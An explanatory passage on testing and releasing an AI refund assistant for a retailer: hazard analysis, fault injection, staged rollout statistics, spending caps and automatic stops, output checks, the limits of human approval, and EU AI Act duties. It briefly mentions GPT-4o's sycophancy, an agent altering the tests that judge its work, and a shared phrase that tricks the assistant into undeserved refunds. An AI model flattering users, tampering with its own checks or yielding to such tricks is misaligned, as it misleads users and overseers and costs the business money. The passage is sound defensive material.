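The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the retailer, these might be paying the wrong person and failing to pay someone who is owed money. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In the retailer's case, the assistant sends payment instructions to the payment service, which confirms the payment, and staff set the limits and see a daily total.

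For each instruction in the diagram, the analysts ask four questions about how it could cause a loss. The table applies them to the refund.

| Way the refund could cause a loss | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't pay when it should | The warehouse received the shoes, but its scan never reached the order record |
| The assistant pays when it shouldn't | The courier's system marks a delivered parcel as lost |
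| The assistant pays too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays before it has checked whose account it is using |
| The assistant stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps paying automatic refunds for a recalled product after the recall has ended |

The last step is to work out what could lead to each case. Suppose the payment service pays a refund, but its confirmation arrives late. The assistant treats the payment as failed and issues a second refund. Neither system has broken down, so testing them separately could easily miss the problem. The retailer can prevent it by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

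This kind of analysis can also reveal a missing connection. A diagram of Knight Capital's trading system should have shown that its $2 million limit couldn't block orders, even if nobody had predicted the mistake on the eighth server.

A language model that can issue refunds is harder to analyse than most equipment, because nobody can list all the conditions under which it will issue one. It is safer to assume that it may take any action its tools allow, and to enforce the refund limit in the payment service. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, and analysts can still overlook a path that isn't in their diagram.

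### Introducing faults on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and watch how far it spreads. They could delay the payment service's confirmation to see whether the assistant pays twice, using dummy accounts so that no real money moves. They could also have a copy of the courier's system report every parcel as lost. The testers should record whether the assistant's answer was right, how many customers the fault would have reached, and how long a person or an automatic limit took to stop it.

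Experiments on AI agents suggest that some kinds of fault do more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues found that failing tools did little harm to most of the models they tested. When Singh and Pawar planted wrong numbers and nothing checked them, most reached the final reports. The studies used different tasks and models, but a likely reason for the difference is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, while a wrong number looks like any other number. The retailer should therefore inject plausible false data as well as breakdowns.

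The rule of three applies here too. If testers inject 300 faults and none spreads, up to 1% of similar faults might still spread.

Testers can also plant faults to measure how well the retailer detects failures. Suppose they plant 50 wrong refunds among the assistant's test results, and the grading program finds 30 of them. If it also finds 60% of real failures, the upper limit after 10,000 clean tests rises from 1,500 failures a day to 2,500. The limit may be higher still, because testers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of.

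## How should a release be planned when some effects cannot be foreseen?

However thoroughly the retailer tests its assistant, some faults will reach customers. The retailer can still limit how many customers a fault affects before someone stops it, and how much of the damage is permanent.

### One per cent of the traffic

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens its use only if measurements stay acceptable. If the first stage covers 1% of the assistant's traffic, it handles 50,000 messages a day. Suppose the old version pays a wrong refund once in 20,000 messages and the new one once in 10,000. The new version would then pay about five wrong refunds a day during the first stage, and the chance of at least one on the first day is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%.

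A single wrong refund proves little, because the old version would cause 2.5 a day in the same traffic. Over D days, the two rates predict 5D and 2.5D failures, and random counts of this kind have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average. With the same 1.96 and 0.84 as in the formula for the number of test runs, the retailer needs

2.5D = 1.96 × √(2.5D) + 0.84 × √(5D)

This gives about four days, but an exact calculation gives five because failures come in whole numbers. The retailer could stop the release if it counts 21 or more wrong refunds in five days. The old rate would produce that many about 2% of the time, and the doubled rate about 81% of the time.

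The calculation assumes that the retailer knows the old rate precisely, which it can learn from the other 99% of its traffic on the same days. If it compared the new version with an equally small group on the old version instead, it would need nine or ten days. The retailer also has to find every wrong refund, which staff can do by checking the 500 or so refund requests the first stage handles each day. But if a failure could occur in any message, and staff read only 1,000 of the 50,000, the test would take 50 times as long, or about eight months.

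Noticing a doubled failure rate takes about 25 wrong refunds whatever the size of the stage, which means five days at 1% of traffic or one day at 5%. Small stages help most with severe faults. If one message in 100 failed and staff took two hours to react, about 42 messages would fail at a 1% stage, compared with 4,200 at full release.

Good early results don't justify a jump to full release. By the rule of three, a day with no wrong refunds at 1% of traffic is still consistent with up to 300 a day at full traffic.

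### What a small first stage misses

Some effects don't grow in proportion to traffic. Suppose the new version sends one extra case to staff per 500 messages, which adds 100 cases a day in the first stage. Staff who can clear 200 more cases a day than they currently receive will keep up. Once the new version handles more than 2% of traffic, a queue forms, and waiting customers open duplicate cases that make it grow faster. Full release would add 10,000 cases a day, not counting duplicates.

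Customers also influence one another. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that always gets an undeserved refund from the new version but never from the old one. They post it online, and each success leads three more people to try it. When the new version handles 1% of traffic, each success leads to an average of 0.03 more, so the trick dies out. It spreads once the new version handles more than a third of traffic, and at full release each success leads to three more.

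A stage can also end too soon. If the retailer retrains its fraud model once a month, a two-week stage may end before the new version's decisions have influenced the model.

Other harms go unnoticed because nobody counts them. A customer who gives up on the assistant may never complain, and the retailer may record the case as solved. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar gap, since no launch test measured sycophancy. The retailer could phone 100 randomly chosen customers a week and ask whether they got the help they needed. It shouldn't rely on customers who write in, because those who have given up are the least likely to write.

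### Keeping some customers on the old version

A company can detect slow effects by keeping a random group of customers on the old version for months after the release. If repeat purchases fall only among customers with the new version, the new version is probably responsible. If they fall in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as the season.

This works only if the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. In the retailer's case, both groups share staff. If the new version lengthens the queue, everyone waits longer, so comparing the groups' waiting times won't reveal the delay.

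Sharing can also make a change look better than it is. Suppose every customer waits three hours, and the retailer then gives half of them a new version that marks all their cases as urgent. Those customers now wait two hours and the others wait four, so the new version seems to save two hours. After full release, every case is marked urgent and everyone waits three hours again.

Retraining can also blur the comparison. If the fraud model learns from both groups, the new version's decisions affect the scores of customers who still have the old version.

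The retailer can reduce these problems by assigning whole regions to each version, provided that each region has its own staff and fraud model. But customers in the same region have things in common, such as the same courier depot, so they provide less information than customers chosen independently. A region with m customers is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent customers, where ρ is the correlation between two customers in the same region. With 100,000 customers per region and a ρ of just 0.001, each region is worth about 990. Twenty regions with two million customers would provide about as much information as 20,000 independent customers.

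Alternatively, the retailer could switch everyone between the two versions each week. The groups then never compete for staff, but this method is unsuitable for slow loops because one week's effects carry over into the next.

### Limiting the damage

If a fault makes the assistant pay refunds it shouldn't, the retailer's loss can't exceed

highest permitted spending per hour × hours until the payments stop

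Suppose the assistant pays up to £120,000 in refunds in a normal busy hour, and the payment service caps refunds at £150,000 an hour. A fault that runs overnight for eight hours could cost £1.2 million. An automatic stop after 15 minutes would limit the cost to £37,500. Limiting the size of each refund would not be enough, because a fault can trigger thousands of small ones.

An automatic stop will sometimes go off by mistake. The retailer could compare each hour's refunds with the usual total for that hour. If the totals follow a normal distribution, a stop set at three standard deviations above average will go off by chance about 12 times a year, and one set at four about once every three and a half years. Extreme totals are more common in practice, for example after Christmas, so there would probably be more false alarms than this.

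A stop should do as little harm as possible. For example, the operator could send new refund requests to staff and let the assistant keep answering other questions. Switching off the whole assistant would leave 5 million messages a day without a reply. The trading firms that stopped trading during the flash crash protected themselves, but they also removed buyers from the market.

Separate refund budgets for each region would keep a fault in one region from using up the other regions' money. This helps little if every region receives the same faulty update at once, so the retailer should update the regions on different days.

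Delays can make actions reversible. If a retailer holds refunds for 24 hours, staff can cancel any approved in error, though honest customers get their money a day later.

The retailer also needs a quick way to withdraw a version, and should rehearse it before the release. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing the wrong code. Restoring the old software doesn't undo everything. The fraud model may already have learned from the new version's decisions, so the retailer should keep a copy of the earlier model and its training data.

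Engineers need a record of the whole run to find out what went wrong, because sending the same message again may give a different answer and the customer's order may have changed since. The record should include the model version, its settings and instructions, every tool result and the final reply. Engineers can then rerun the assistant from any point in the conversation to test a suspected cause.

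### Letting the model vary but checking the result

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a way to use language models in business processes without requiring them to give the same answer every time. The model works freely inside a "Deterministic Envelope", where its results are provisional. A result becomes official only if it passes a check whose conditions people set beforehand.

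The check ignores differences that don't matter to later steps. If π(y) stands for the properties of a result y that do matter, two results are equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

In the paper's invented example, an AI agent has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. One run meets all seven of the check's conditions, including that the agent has not altered the tests used to judge its work. A second run uses an unapproved software library, so the check rejects it even though the program may work. A third uses different code from the first but has the same relevant properties, so the check accepts it as equivalent.

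How much freedom the model should have depends on how easily someone can check the result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Wide freedom and automatic acceptance | Acceptance with spot checks or a later review |
| Irreversible | Little freedom and a strict check before the action | Human approval, or no language model at all |

For the retailer, the relevant properties of a refund might be the order, the recipient and the amount. The payment service could check that the recipient placed the order and that the warehouse has the returned item. The retailer then wouldn't have to predict what might mislead the assistant. The check would catch a payment to the wrong person whether a typing error, a new model or a rounding difference had caused it.

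However, Mandl and colleagues have not tested their concept. They cite one study of related controls, in which checking an agent's output had mixed effects on whether repeated runs matched. Most set-ups became fully repeatable only when the software also checked the format of the agent's plan before the agent used any tools. This is some evidence for early checks, but repeatable results can still be wrong.

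The check also covers only what its designers thought to include. In the bank account example, the requirements don't mention lowercase letters, so one accepted program may allow them and another may not. If the refund policy allows £20 to £40 for a damaged coat, two customers with the same damage could get different amounts, and both payments would pass the check.

Checking results one at a time can't detect that there are too many of them. Each of 10,000 cases might be reasonable to pass to staff, yet together they would overwhelm the queue, so the retailer would still need caps and stops. If a second language model does the checking, the check itself can vary, a problem that Mandl and colleagues leave open.

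### When human approval fails

Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is not a safeguard. People stop paying attention when there is almost never anything to correct, and they gradually lose the skills needed to notice a mistake.

His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with an unclear error message, and operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times without realizing that each restart delivered another overdose. The machine caused six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

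One example can't establish Dickerson's general conclusion that the illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight. The Therac-25's operators had little information to help them judge an error message. Human approval may work better if people check fewer cases and can see evidence that doesn't come from the machine.

Suppose 250 of the retailer's 50,000 daily refund requests would lead to a wrong refund. If staff spent a minute checking each request, they would need 833 hours a day and find an error in only one of every 200. If boredom made them miss 70% of the errors, they would stop 75 wrong refunds. Now suppose they check only 2,500 requests selected by a fraud score, and 125 of these, or one in 20, would lead to a wrong refund. If staff caught 80% of those, they would stop 100 wrong refunds with a twentieth of the work. The retailer can measure the real catch rates by planting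 wrong refunds among the requests. Staff should also see the order record, since a well-written explanation from the assistant can make a wrong refund look right.

### Foresight or recovery?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought societies should mostly rely on resilience when dangers are uncertain, because people who try to prevent every possible harm spend much of their effort on harms that would never have happened.

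He also warned that avoiding risk can itself cause harm. If a new version of the assistant would cut wrong refunds from 500 a day to 250, testing it for four more weeks would mean 7,000 extra wrong refunds.

Suppose the retailer's release has ten possible faults, each with a 5% chance of occurring and a cost of £100,000 if it does, for an expected loss of £50,000. For the same money, the retailer can either buy tests that prevent four of the faults or prepare to reverse part of the damage from any of them. The tests would reduce the expected loss by £20,000, so preparing to reverse the damage is the better choice if it would recover more than 40% of the loss from each fault.

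| | Expected loss if 70% of the damage is reversible | Expected loss if 20% is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Recovery only | £15,000 | £40,000 |
| Both | £9,000 | £24,000 |

Recovery is better than prevention in the first column because it also works for faults that nobody foresaw. In the second column, prevention is better because most of the damage is permanent.

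Trial and error is also unacceptable when the harm is irreversible. The retailer can count 25 wrong refunds and then correct most of them. But if the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, nothing can undo the disclosure. If the retailer foresees this outcome, it can prevent it by not giving the assistant access to addresses, even without knowing which message might cause it.

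### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The retailer's assistant probably isn't one, because ordinary customer service is not among the listed uses, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes user assistance unrelated to safety from the definition of a safety component. The assistant could count as high-risk if it decided which customers may buy on credit.

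The European Commission's *Article 15* sets a rule on feedback loops for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any remaining loops. All high-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backup and fail-safe plans for this.

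This rule does not cover every feedback loop that can cause problems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one reason why the data a model receives may stop resembling its training data, whether or not the outputs are biased. The retailer's queue of duplicate cases is also a feedback loop, and it can grow without any bias or any learning by the model.

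Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, on how it interacts with other AI systems. According to the Commission's *Recital 155*, this monitoring should help providers correct problems in time, particularly in systems that continue to learn. The Commission must publish guidance, with a voluntary template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

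The amendment did not postpone Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful because the postponed part of the Act contains both the rules on which systems are high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Systems already in use before the new dates are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

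Another change may help companies like the retailer. The European Union now lets providers and users of ordinary AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. The provision mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. It sets strict conditions and doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

### A one-page test plan

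If the retailer wants to replace the model behind its assistant, it should write down the expected effect and the stopping rule before the release, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The stages follow from the earlier examples, since 5% is large enough for a growing staff queue to show and 50% is large enough for a refund trick to spread.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Change | Use a new model, with the same instructions, tools and refund limits |
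| Expected effect | Staff receive 5% fewer cases, and wrong refunds stay at 1 in 20,000 messages |
| Possible spread | Longer queues for all customers, refund tricks shared online, and a fraud model that learns from the new model's decisions |
| Stages | 1% of customers for five days, 5% and 20% for a week each, then 50% until two weeks after the next retraining of the fraud model; one region keeps the old model for six months |
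| Measure | Check every refund in the first stage against the order record, count the cases waiting each morning, and phone 100 randomly chosen customers a week |
| Stopping rule | Return to the old model after 21 wrong refunds in the first stage, 500 cases left overnight, or one disclosure of another customer's data; set a new limit on wrong refunds for each later stage; the payment service stops automatic refunds at £150,000 an hour |
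| Person responsible | The customer-service manager on duty, who can withdraw the new model at any hour without asking for permission |
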